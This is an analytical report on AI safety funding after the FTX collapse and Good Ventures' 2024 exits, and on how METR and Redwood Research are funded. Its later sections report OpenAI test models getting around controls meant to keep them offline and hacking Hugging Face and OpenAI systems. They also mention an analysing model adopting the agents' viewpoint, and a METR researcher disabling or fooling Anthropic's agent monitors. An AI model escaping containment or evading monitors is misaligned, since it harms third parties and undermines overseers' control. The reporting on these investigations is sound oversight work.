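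Some researchers at leading universities never received the money promised to them, while others tried to repay grants before a court could order them to, according to a summary of Reuters' reporting by ABI (2023), an association of bankruptcy professionals. Multi-year grants were especially exposed. The news organization ProPublica, which had a grant from another Bankman-Fried foundation, learned that its payments for April 2023 and April 2024 were on hold. Its leaders told staff that they would continue the work with other resources, which a researcher living on a single grant did not have.

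The total that went unpaid is uncertain. Press reports at the time said $90 million had gone through the Future Fund. Subtracting that from commitments of $160 million to $210 million would leave $70 million to $120 million unpaid, but the $90 million may itself be an older count of commitments.

### How a bankrupt company can take back a gift

Grantees who had received their money soon learned that they might have to return it. When a company goes bankrupt, the people who manage its estate (its remaining property) try to recover as much as they can for creditors. US law lets them reverse certain earlier payments, which is known as clawback. They can do this if the company made the payment to cheat its creditors, or, even without bad intent, if it was insolvent and got less than fair value in return. A gift easily fits the second description. Someone who sold the company something in good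 faith can usually keep a fair price for it, but a charity has more trouble showing that it gave the donor anything of equal value. The main federal rule covers payments from the two years before the bankruptcy, which included all of the Future Fund's grants because it had existed for only nine months.

FTX's estate also argued that the gifts were not really charitable. It sued over $71 million from FTX's philanthropic and life science arms, claiming that the money came from mixed FTX and Alameda accounts and that Bankman-Fried had used it to buy goodwill and political influence, according to The Block's *FTX administrators file to recover $71M*.

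AI safety groups differed widely in their ability to respond. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, had received $1.25 million. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC wrote that it believed this money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It set aside the full sum, intending to return it once the bankruptcy made clear how, unless creditors unexpectedly got all their money back. ARC called the decision straightforward because most of the grant was unspent and other supporters were happy to fill the gap.

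The Center for AI Safety, known for a 2023 statement that called AI extinction risk a global priority, had received much more. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reports that almost a year after the bankruptcy, the estate asked the court for permission to subpoena the center about at least $6.5 million in transfers. The request does not establish whether the center repaid anything.

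Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley, had already spent nearly everything. The estate demanded $5 million that it claimed had helped to buy the venue, a former hotel, according to Protos. Lightcone's own account is that it received about $4 million and that almost all of it had gone to shared offices, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum by the time FTX failed. It offered a large part of its remaining assets and cash, and the estate refused without a counteroffer. By early 2023 Lightcone had run out of money, and it stayed in the red until about the third quarter. It asked its two biggest funders, Open Philanthropy and SFF, for money to return to creditors. Open Philanthropy refused, and SFF's grant that year barely covered the debts Lightcone already had. (Lightcone later lost Good Ventures' money as well.)

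Effective Ventures, a charity that housed many effective altruism projects, returned all its FTX money. Its US arm agreed to return the $22.5 million it had received in 2022, and the group repaid about $26.8 million in total. Habryka guessed in *Habryka's quick takes* that Open Philanthropy was covering the cost. He was told that the funding was already in place and that new donations would not pay for the settlement. BERI, which supports university research on catastrophic risks, also returned all its FTX money after a settlement.

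The estate collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court, according to the *FTX examiner report*. Its lawyers concluded that the smallest gifts would cost more to pursue than they were worth, yet some recipients of less than $50,000 got demand letters. The deadline for lawsuits passed in November 2024. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that grantees were then probably safe unless the estate had already sued them or they had agreed to extend the deadline. Until then, a cautious nonprofit that held FTX money could not count on it to cover future expenses.

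### Open Philanthropy's pause and higher bar

Open Philanthropy quickly paused most new grants for AI safety, pandemic preparedness and the effective altruism community. It kept its existing commitments, made some urgent grants, and provided money that core grantees needed to avoid damaging disruption. The pause ended around the turn of the year, but Open Philanthropy did not announce this until 30 January 2023.

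During the pause, staff worked out a stricter standard for future grants. They ranked nearly all of Open Philanthropy's grants in these areas from the previous 18 months, along with some grants by FTX-linked funders. They placed one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. They then considered how far down the list they could afford to go. About 40% of Open Philanthropy's grant money from those 18 months would have qualified outright, and another 30% would have qualified under some conditions. Karnofsky's best single estimate was that 55% of the money would have qualified. He did not think the other 45% had gone to bad grants, but he expected to end support for more organizations than usual.

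FTX was only part of the reason. Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, lost value. Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* explains that Open Philanthropy had already changed its plans in the middle of the year, months before FTX failed. By March 2024 it had recovered about half of the loss.

Karnofsky's planning figures can be used to estimate how much grantees lose when share prices fall. If investments return 5% a year after inflation, a donor who spends 8% of the initial capital every year will run out in about 20 years, and one who spends 5.5% will run out in about 50. A loss of $1 billion therefore cuts sustainable spending by $55 million to $80 million a year. Open Philanthropy conservatively assumed that 30% to 50% of its money would go to catastrophic risks and related work, so this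 part of the budget would lose about $17 million to $40 million a year, roughly what the Future Fund had been giving to AI safety.

Open Philanthropy also invited applications from people hurt by the collapse. They could apply if the Future Fund had never paid them, if they wanted to set money aside for creditors, or if they had been counting on a grant from another recipient of the fund's money. They had to meet the same standard as other applicants, though staff would consider the benefits of stability. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, Open Philanthropy warned that a sizable fraction might not meet that standard.

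Some people in the field thought Open Philanthropy should be more generous. They argued that the researchers and ideas were still available and the Future Fund's staff had already vetted the projects, so additional funding should now be unusually effective. Others replied that the Future Fund had made its grants when money was abundant, and that weak projects should get about three months' pay to wind down rather than another year of support. Open Philanthropy's new standard for grants was closer to the second view.

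It also declined to guarantee grantees against clawbacks. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that such a guarantee might backfire by giving an estate more reason to sue small charities that could not pay on their own.

### What other donors replaced

Open Philanthropy has not published a single total for its aid to the Future Fund's grantees, and it lists the grants to organizations on separate pages. It lists $753,162 for individuals who needed support to change careers, which suggests that some of them gave up the work the Future Fund had paid for.

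Smaller donors reacted quickly too. The nonprofit Nonlinear announced emergency funding on 13 November, and others set up crowdfunding and a job matching service. SFF gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2023, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, including grants to ARC's evaluation team and the evaluator Apollo Research. That was a large sum for SFF, but it is unclear how much of it replaced lost FTX money. By the same count, SFF gave less than half as much in 2024.

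These efforts did not fill the gap in the first year. Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants fell in 2023, and Berger wrote that its overall giving on catastrophic risks had not yet increased much. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* reports that in September 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund was short $450,000 a month for the next six months. The shortage was partly due to a change in the fund's relationship with Open Philanthropy, not only to FTX's collapse.

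In the longer run, the collapse gave Open Philanthropy a reason to put more money into the field. Its staff usually assume that the benefit of funding grows with the logarithm of the total, so halving the total doubles the value of an extra dollar. The loss of the Future Fund had cut their forecast of future money for catastrophic risks by more than half. Berger therefore planned to roughly double spending on these risks over the next few years, if staff could find enough grants above the new funding bar.

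### Why the survivors became more dependent

If a research group got 50% of its income from Open Philanthropy, 30% from the Future Fund and 20% from others, losing the Future Fund would have raised Open Philanthropy's share to 71%, even if Open Philanthropy gave no more than before. If Open Philanthropy had then replaced the missing money, its share would have reached 80%. That would have restored the group's budget but made losing Open Philanthropy's support more dangerous.

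The Future Fund and Open Philanthropy were also not fully independent of each other. Nick Beckstead, who led the Future Fund, had come from Open Philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy set its standards partly by how much it expected FTX to give. Both fortunes also came from technology, and cryptocurrency and technology shares fell together in 2022. Donors whose wealth is in AI company shares could face the same problem. A second funder with an unrelated source of money would have protected nonprofits better.

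The regranting program ended with the Future Fund, and AI safety lost more than 100 people who could start a grant without Open Philanthropy's approval. The number of projects that closed is unknown. Of the 262 grants the fund had made by June, 119 were for less than $50,000, and researchers who take another job do not usually announce that a project has ended. Total spending is a poor substitute for a count. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) finds a steady decline in effective altruism grantmaking since 2022, but its author later added data that changed some of the conclusions, and the totals include global health as well as AI. Counting the closed projects would require following up on each grantee and separating those who lost unpaid grants from those who returned money or failed to meet Open Philanthropy's new bar.

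## Good Ventures in 2024: a funder leaves selected areas

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes". Unlike FTX, it was solvent, and it planned to keep increasing its giving in most of the areas it already supported. The exits made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said that by default it would not enter new causes in the near term. In March, Berger (2024) had put Open Philanthropy's annual giving at over $750 million. If nearly all of that came from Good Ventures, the exits were worth at most about $40 million a year. But a group that worked only on an excluded subject could lose all the money it got from its main funder.

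Good Ventures had already told the immediately affected grantees. It apologized to them and wrote that the decision did not reflect the value of their work. On 14 June, Berger (2024) shared the news on the Effective Altruism Forum in *An update from Good Ventures* and apologized for the "negative surprise". One commenter pointed out that US employers must give more notice when they lay off many people at once, because those people will all be looking for similar jobs. The commenter also asked how long grantees would have, but nobody replied with a timetable.

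### Which areas lost funding

Good Ventures did not publish a list of the areas it was leaving. Berger gave one example, digital minds, meaning research on whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. Open Philanthropy's staff had only wanted to explore this as a new focus area, so it was not strictly an exit.

Moskovitz told critics in the comments on *An update from Good Ventures* that he was withdrawing from the rationality community. This is a loose network around the forum LessWrong whose members try to reason more accurately and took up AI risk early. "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore," he wrote. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, the research group Rethink Priorities reported losing support for its work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. It thought it had probably also lost significant money for work on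 digital sentience, but called that estimate speculative.

On 1 October 2025, Berger announced a partial reversal. Good Ventures would again consider funding work on digital minds, along with "a wider range" of right-of-center AI policy work and a few smaller areas. The phrase "a wider range" implies that Good Ventures had previously limited its funding of right-of-center policy work but had not ruled it out entirely.

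| Area | Evidence of an exclusion | October 2025 update |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | Berger named it in June 2024 | Open again |
| Rationality community | Moskovitz confirmed it in forum replies | Not named |
| Farmed invertebrates | Rethink Priorities reported it; Moskovitz said he was unconvinced by insect welfare | Not named |
| Wild animals | Rethink Priorities reported it | Not named |
| Right-of-center AI policy | Only the wording of the 2025 update | Wider range, case by case |
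| Macrostrategy (big-picture research on humanity's future) | Only the wording of the 2025 update | Case by case |
| Some gene editing | One forum commenter's list | Not named |

AI evaluation was not among the areas Good Ventures left. Moskovitz wrote that AI safety deserved more of his attention, so evaluation groups may have benefited from the exits.

### Why the donors pulled back

Good Ventures said it left these areas because it had expanded too fast and each new cause took up its leaders' time. Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, suspected that "limited capacity" was a euphemism. He guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna did not value some of this work and wanted to avoid causes that were weird or bad for their reputation. Moskovitz first called the second part of this "basically right", then withdrew the comment because readers thought it was only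 about public relations.

He explained more fully that energy, attention, tolerance for stress and political influence are all scarcer than money, and that he had cut areas where he had little conviction and expected a lot of trouble. Insect welfare, for example, cost little, but he had long considered it without being persuaded, and similar small areas kept adding up.

Moskovitz had once proposed endowing an independent grantmaker, but his team told him that critics would still hold him responsible for its grants. He came to agree, citing his experience in San Francisco, where many people disliked him because they believed he had supported the district attorney Chesa Boudin. He said that he had not voted for Boudin, that his only connection was a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that later backed Boudin, and that clarifying this publicly had barely helped.

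He had also lost some confidence in the people who chose his grants. He had tried to deal with the problem one grant at a time, but his first impression of a grant did not predict well whether he would later regret it. "Empirically, I don't sufficiently trust OPs judgement either," he wrote. Open Philanthropy's rise had depended on two donors letting a large staff decide. If those donors feel they must answer for every grant, hiring more staff won't remove the limit on how many grants they can answer for.

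Moskovitz also disliked being the only large donor. FTX's arrival had given him hope that others would follow, and he accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the time the field had since lost in finding more funders. Berger called the reliance on Good Ventures a "structural risk" and said Open Philanthropy would speed up its work with other donors.

A funder's exit does not diversify a field's funding unless another funder comes in. If Good Ventures left a group that gets 80% of its income from Good Ventures and 20% from ten small donors, the group would have the same ten donors and a fifth of its budget.

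### Lightcone's funding crisis

Habryka objected that the new policy blacklisted certain methods and associations more than it narrowed priorities. Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to fund Lightcone, even though Lightcone worked on AI safety, which was still a priority. Moskovitz replied that he could not get to know every grantee, so he had needed to cut in "broad strokes".

Open Philanthropy had been one of Lightcone's three big funders, along with the FTX Future Fund and SFF. Habryka very roughly estimates that each provided about a third of Lightcone's funding in 2022. Longterm Wiki's *Lightcone Infrastructure*, a third-party database entry marked as having failed a source check, lists $4.5 million from Open Philanthropy over two years from September 2022. Spread evenly, that would be a similar share, 28% of the roughly $8 million a year Lightcone spent at its peak.

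Open Philanthropy had begun to withdraw from Lightcone Infrastructure before the announcement. *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) describes another $2.96 million over two years, with $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects and $370,000 as an "exit grant" for everything else Lightcone did. Lightcone's budget meanwhile shrank to about $3 million a year, so the first part of the grant, at $1.3 million a year, was equal to more than 40% of it. Lightcone may therefore have become more dependent on Open Philanthropy even though it was receiving less.

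Eli Rose, who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, later wrote that Good Ventures left before staff had decided whether to renew that grant, and that he was unsure what they would have decided. He thought LessWrong had been strongly positive for AI safety. In a survey Open Philanthropy ran in 2020, LessWrong also did better per dollar than the career advice group 80,000 Hours, although Rose cautioned that such surveys are bad at detecting harm because most of the people who answer them have been helped by the projects.

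By late 2024 Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and expected to need $3 million from donors over the next 12 months. At that rate its reserves would have lasted 24 days. SFF was still giving, but about half of its grant recommenders usually had to recuse themselves because they were friends with Lightcone's staff. An advance that had helped pay for the FTX settlement also halved what Lightcone received from SFF.

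Habryka appealed to LessWrong's readers for $3 million, and by 19 January 2025 they had given just over $2.1 million. He had expected that raising less than $2 million would probably mean closing Lightcone or making very deep cuts. Lightcone put off a $1 million interest payment on Lighthaven, its Berkeley venue, and made it later in 2025 with help from SFF and another fund. That December, Habryka (2025) asked for money again in *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone*. He expected to shut Lightcone down and start selling Lighthaven if he could not raise or secure commitments for at least $1.4 million.

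Good Ventures was only partly responsible for Lightcone's financial trouble. Lightcone had also lost FTX's funding, paid large legal bills, and taken on an expensive building while FTX was encouraging it to expand. It survived partly because of a few rich individuals, including the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who each gave $1 million in 2023. Lightcone could also ask for donations from the thousands of regular readers who valued the site. An evaluator whose reports mostly reach a few companies and officials would find it much harder to raise $2 million that way.

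### Do grantees avoid what the donor dislikes?

People may drop a project, or never propose it, because they expect Good Ventures to object. This would be more worrying than a funding cut, which the people involved at least know about.

Moskovitz conceded in the forum discussion that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He did not work in Open Philanthropy's office and was accepting Habryka's account of how people there felt, so the remark is weaker evidence than it sounds and is mainly about grantmakers, not grantees.

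Habryka had built Lightspeed Grants to help donors other than Tallinn give money away. He largely stopped working on it because Open Philanthropy, whose staff he said had discouraged the work for years, cut its funding for everything at Lightcone except LessWrong. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear it. If Habryka's account is right, the dominant funder helped to stall a project that might have brought in other funders. But this is not an example of self-censorship, because Habryka never hid his interest in the project and only lost the money to pursue it.

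Other testimony is weaker. An anonymous commenter reported that Open Philanthropy's staff had been told from above that certain work was over, and that nobody suggested they look for another donor. Berger replied that Open Philanthropy was open to funding such work with a new partner. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, argues that repeatedly having to justify oneself to funders has a "severe warping effect" on people's work. Anonymous donors support his writing about AI unconditionally, so he has experienced the alternative, but his complaint is about grant applications in general, not Good Ventures. None of these people cite a survey of grantees.

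Many people criticized Open Philanthropy under their own names in that discussion, which suggests that fear was not universal. But the loudest critic had already lost his funding, and a group waiting for a renewal had more reason to stay quiet. If such a group said nothing, readers can't tell whether it was being cautious or had no complaint.

The exclusions were vague, which probably made people more inclined to avoid any work that might fall under them. Another commenter wanted research on paying AI systems to reveal that they are misaligned, and saw this as closely connected to work on digital minds. In 2024, a researcher with that idea would have had to guess whether it was excluded. Moskovitz chose to say less about specific decisions because he felt that every detail he gave started another fight. That is an understandable reaction to a hostile comment section, but it left the limits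 of the exclusions unclear.

Good Ventures can be defended on the grounds that donors may choose what to fund, and that stating what they won't fund lets others fill the gap. No donor has a duty to pay for work they don't believe in, and one commenter thought the excluded projects would be healthier with backers who wholeheartedly supported them. There is some evidence that other funders are filling the gap. The Navigation Fund agreed to sustain Rethink Priorities' insect work through 2026, and Longview now has a fund for digital minds. But this defense depends on the donor stating its limits, which Good Ventures mostly did not do. Several commenters asked for a list of the excluded areas so that they could fund them themselves.

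If the exits were only a matter of donor choice, researchers should have taken excluded projects to other funders and continued working on neighboring topics that Good Ventures still supported. Self-censorship would reduce work on those neighboring topics, or on excluded topics even where other money was available. Comparing applications to SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund from before and after June 2024 could show which happened. A confidential survey could also ask grantees whether they had dropped or reworded a particular project, using groups that never relied on Good Ventures as a comparison.

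The 2025 reversal offers another check. If researchers who already had money from elsewhere began proposing digital minds projects only after Good Ventures reopened the area, that would suggest they had been holding back, though interest in the subject might have grown anyway.

### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026 Habryka returned to the problem he had worked on with Lightspeed. *Lightcone Commons* announces a grant process with quarterly rounds, open to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round on condition that others matched it. Moskovitz planned to put in about $5 million, and $10 million over the first year if the round went well. Two anonymous donors and several smaller funders together pledged roughly $9 million more. On those tentative figures, the effective number of funders was about 4, and Moskovitz's share was around a fifth.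 Habryka expected the funders to give out $15 million to $25 million.

Funders can choose projects themselves or rely on evaluators, the people who assess grant applications. Each funder or evaluator ranks the projects and decides how much money each project should get. When two funders want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose Tallinn, with $10 million, would give a project up to $150,000, and Moskovitz, with $5 million, would give it up to $100,000. Tallinn pays two-thirds of the first $100,000 and Moskovitz pays one-third, then Tallinn pays the last $50,000 alone. If Moskovitz doesn't want to fund the project, Tallinn can still pay the full $150,000, because no funder can block another's grant.

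This gives Moskovitz the control he demanded over his own money, but not over other funders' money. It also gives applicants less reason to write for a single donor. However, all participating funders can read the applications, so an applicant nervous about Moskovitz might still tone a proposal down.

Habryka has a lot of influence over the process because he personally selects most of the people who assess applications and is an assessor himself. Mowshowitz says in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that he is also an assessor. Funders with staff to spare can limit the problem of Habryka's influence by bringing their own assessors.

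The first recommendations were due around 23 October 2026. The organization that Good Ventures had stopped funding runs the platform, which charges up to 3% on top of each grant. At that rate, $5 million from Moskovitz would bring in at most $150,000 in fees.

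## METR and Redwood Research: one investigation, two ways of being funded

METR raises money from many donors and refuses it from anyone who works at a frontier AI company, while Redwood Research depends mainly on Coefficient Giving. In August 2026 they published a joint investigation of an incident at OpenAI, which offers a chance to see whether their donors or OpenAI limited the work more.

The incident happened in July, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

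### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 July that it was working with METR and Redwood on an outside assessment of the models' behavior, which would also inform its own technical report. The security firm CrowdStrike was already helping OpenAI check what the models had done inside the two companies' networks.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, did the work for the nonprofits. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in detail. The three investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to conceal what they were doing. Six closely matched questions in a general proposal for such investigations that METR had published the day before. OpenAI asked for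 the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed to the misbehavior. That question could have helped OpenAI shift blame onto the test, but it was fair because many of the tasks turned out to be impossible to complete as instructed.

METR's proposal had also included questions that the agreement left out:

- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances
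- how the behavior arose in training and what could be done about it

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR considered it central to find out what "motives" drove such misbehavior and how training and deployment produced them. The investigators could study the first question but not the second. They also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes, so the joint report does not establish whether OpenAI was careless.

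OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, officially 26 June to 13 July. But nearly all the evidence came from 7 July or later, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives only that last week as the period OpenAI asked the nonprofits to examine. Agents went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI's reason for ending the period on that date was that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then.

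The investigators interviewed about nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for data, but they had no direct access to the company's infrastructure. They also could not question the main model involved. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators' main evidence was transcripts of what each agent did and how it reasoned. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but invited them back twice as gaps in the transcripts became clear.

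| Visit | Transcripts available | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Time to study the agents' messages, which arrived in full late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Most of the activity in the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Probably less than a tenth of the relevant activity |

After the first visit, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions. On 3 August they asked for much broader data, but offered to continue without it if they could describe the gap. OpenAI accepted, saying that collecting the data would take substantially longer. After the second visit, OpenAI repeated one of the investigators' checks on a larger sample and found that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the agents' activity. It then supplied a much fuller set of transcripts, selected by a simple search that the investigators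 could inspect.

OpenAI deserves credit for this, since it could have published a report based on less than a third of the evidence. But the investigators had no way to make OpenAI provide the rest.

### Who controlled the text, and who paid

OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other nonpublic information. The private version of the report included more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 of them, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model had been trained.

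The report opens with a statement about redactions, meant to protect readers from misleading cuts. Its authors state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so in the text. This helps readers by telling them what the authors think of the cuts, but its value depends on the authors' willingness to complain about a company whose cooperation they will need again.

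METR relies on good working relationships with AI companies, and the investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident. They acknowledged in a footnote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process". They stood by their findings but had changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. OpenAI published its own report on the same day, and the investigators had not seen it in advance.

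OpenAI gave the investigators free use of its models but did not pay for the investigation. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth, roughly the size of SFF's average grant in 2025. By their last visit, OpenAI had also raised the limit on how fast they could use the models to ten times its original level.

They needed this help because many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), far more than three people could read in six days. AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol therefore did most of the analysis. Sol had also run some of the agents in the attack, though only about 5% of them. The investigators caught it making mistakes and uncritically adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but could not rule this out.

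A donor could have paid for another company's model to do the reading, but that might not have solved the problem, because OpenAI might well have refused to send its confidential records to a competitor.

In the comments on the report's LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one reader criticized OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash, and thought legislation might have to require this. The comparison is useful because METR and Redwood, unlike crash investigators, needed permission from the company they were investigating, however well OpenAI treated them once they had access.

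### METR's donors and its rules about gifts

METR split from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and became its own nonprofit in December 2023. Its first large institutional funding came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organization TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports a total of about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with RAND to develop tests for dangerous AI abilities. About $17 million of that was for METR.

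METR now names many supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Sijbrandij Foundation, the Astralis Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It has also received money through pooled funds at Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, and through SFF's recommendations. The AI Security Institute also supports it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, so METR already has some government money.

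Several of these donors were not set up to fund AI safety, which should make METR less vulnerable to a change of opinion within that field. But the list doesn't include amounts, so it doesn't show how concentrated METR's funding is. The same 20 donors would give a group an effective number of funders of about 3.8 if one gave half the money and the others split the rest evenly, but only about 1.2 if that one gave 90%.

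METR's fundraising has accelerated. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, more than four times its share of the Canary money. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so even if it spent $1 million a year per employee on all costs, including salaries and computing, $71 million would last about 17 months. This estimate is rough because METR intends to grow and some of the commitments may arrive over several years. METR also has to compete with AI companies for researchers, and the companies' rising pay makes good staff expensive.

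METR takes no money from AI companies, unlike some evaluators that do paid work for them, but it has changed its rule on gifts from the companies' employees. It used to be open to gifts from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. That rule would have stopped a chief executive from buying influence directly. It still allowed people whose salaries and shares depended on the companies to provide, together, up to nearly half of METR's income.

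The present rule is much stricter. METR's *Why donate?* says that METR cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The words "or at the direction of" matter because many wealthy donors give through donor-advised funds. A donor puts money or shares into an account at a charity, which makes grants from it later. Because the charity legally owns the money and sends the check, a ban on gifts *by* employees might not have covered these grants. The stricter rule means METR cannot ask Anthropic's and OpenAI's staff for money just as many of them are becoming rich.

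The wording does not mention former employees, or people who own shares in an AI company but have never worked there. Such donors may have as much to lose from a damaging evaluation as an employee does. METR's conflict-of-interest policy offers some further protection. According to METR's public summary, the policy's highest priority is that assessments of companies are accurate and impartial. METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose any that remain in the relevant report. The footnote about judgment calls in the Hugging Face report is a good example. A reader worried about donors' investments would still have to find out what each donor on METR's list owns.

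### Is METR a Coefficient Giving grantee?

Some commentators count METR among Coefficient Giving's grantees, but METR's list of supporters does not include Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures. The list ends with "many others", so the omission does not prove that none of them funds METR. But it would be strange for METR to thank several small foundations and leave out the largest funder in the field, so METR is probably not a significant direct grantee.

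The mistake may come from confusing METR with ARC. Until the end of 2023, METR's staff worked for ARC, which also did theoretical research, and any grant that Open Philanthropy made to ARC in those years went to the parent organization. Such a grant could count as METR's only if it were known to have paid for the evaluation team, and even then it would not show who has funded METR since the split. ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, had advised Open Philanthropy on AI, which may make the financial tie seem closer than it was.

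Some of Moskovitz's money could still reach METR through SFF, which he now helps to fund. Even then, Coefficient Giving's staff would not have chosen METR and could not have ended its support by declining a renewal.

This distance helps METR when it assesses Anthropic, in which Moskovitz and Tuna have a financial interest. METR published external reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in March, May, October and November 2026. Skeptical readers of those reviews may still have many questions about METR's donors, but they need not start with Anthropic's best-known philanthropic shareholder.

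### Redwood's grant and its accounts

Coefficient Giving granted Redwood $36,566,000 in November 2025. If Redwood counted all of it as income for that year, Coefficient Giving's share of the total would have been 97% with $1 million from other donors, or 79% with $10 million. The share would have fallen below half only if other donors gave more than $36.6 million.

Given the size of its recommendations for 2026, Coefficient Giving is almost certainly still Redwood's majority funder.

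Yearly shares and yearly revenue can both mislead, however. One claim is that Redwood's revenue "collapsed" to $22,060, which would not pay one researcher for a year. That figure, even if it is right, does not show that Redwood was short of money.

The explanation lies in how US nonprofits usually account for gifts. When a donor promises several years of money without conditions, a nonprofit that uses accrual accounting records the whole amount as revenue at the time of the promise, before all the cash arrives. If the promise has conditions, the nonprofit records the revenue only once it has met them. Suppose a group spends $12 million a year. Its main donor promises $33 million, paid in three equal installments, and other donors give $1 million a year. The figures below are in millions of dollars and ignore the small discount that accountants apply to future payments.

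| Year | Revenue in the accounts | Cash received | Spending | Main donor's share of revenue | Main donor's share of cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 12 | 12 | 97% | 92% |
| 2 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 0% | 92% |
| 3 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 0% | 92% |

In the second year, the group has the same staff, budget and dependence on one donor, even though its revenue falls by 97% and that donor seems to have disappeared. The first year is just as easy to misread in the opposite direction, because the group seems to have nearly three times as much money as it can spend.

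One year's revenue is therefore not enough to tell a crisis from the second year of a large grant. Redwood's annual tax return, Form 990, can help because it also reports spending and net assets. If spending stayed level while net assets fell, Redwood was spending money it had already recorded as revenue. If spending also dropped sharply, Redwood was shrinking. Either way, new funding came in late 2025, when Coefficient Giving made its $36.6 million grant. By the following summer, Redwood's chief scientist was at OpenAI examining the Hugging Face attack.

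The top-funder share for a group like Redwood should be averaged over the years each grant is meant to cover. In the example, this gives a steady 92%. The average also shows more clearly when the group is at risk. Its accounts look worst in the second year, but its staff should start to worry in the third, when the last installment has arrived and the donor has not yet promised more.

Berger is probably right that the infrastructure Redwood represents would not exist without philanthropy, but that does not mean only Coefficient Giving could have paid for it. METR raised $71 million from a list of donors that does not include Coefficient Giving. However, METR has advantages in attracting donors who are not AI specialists. Its measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete are widely cited, and the New York Times has profiled it, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). A less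 famous group could not assume that the same donors would fund it.

### How the difference in funding matters

Redwood has more reason than METR to consider its main donor, Coefficient Giving, when it chooses what to work on. Redwood may agree completely with Coefficient Giving's priorities, which would be unsurprising because the funder helped start it. But if Redwood's researchers wanted to pursue something that Coefficient Giving did not value and would not fund, other donors would have to give tens of millions of dollars to keep the organization at its present size.

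METR has more donors to choose from, but it is less free to choose which companies it examines. Its first Frontier Risk Report assessed whether AI agents inside AI companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission. It covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to nonpublic information about how they used them. This access let METR draw a firmer conclusion than in earlier projects. It found that agents could plausibly start a small operation of this kind but could not hide a large one from an active investigation by the company. METR could not have made this assessment of a company that refused to take part, however much money METR's donors gave.

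METR's access has improved. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* reproduces a statement in which METR called its early evaluations informal and wrote that it did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments about access. By March 2026 a METR researcher had spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the systems that monitor its AI agents for misbehavior. The researcher disabled or fooled several of them with modest effort, and METR was able to publish that unflattering result.

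Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have also provided tokens for METR's work, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Free tokens are easier to replace than access, because donors could pay for tokens.

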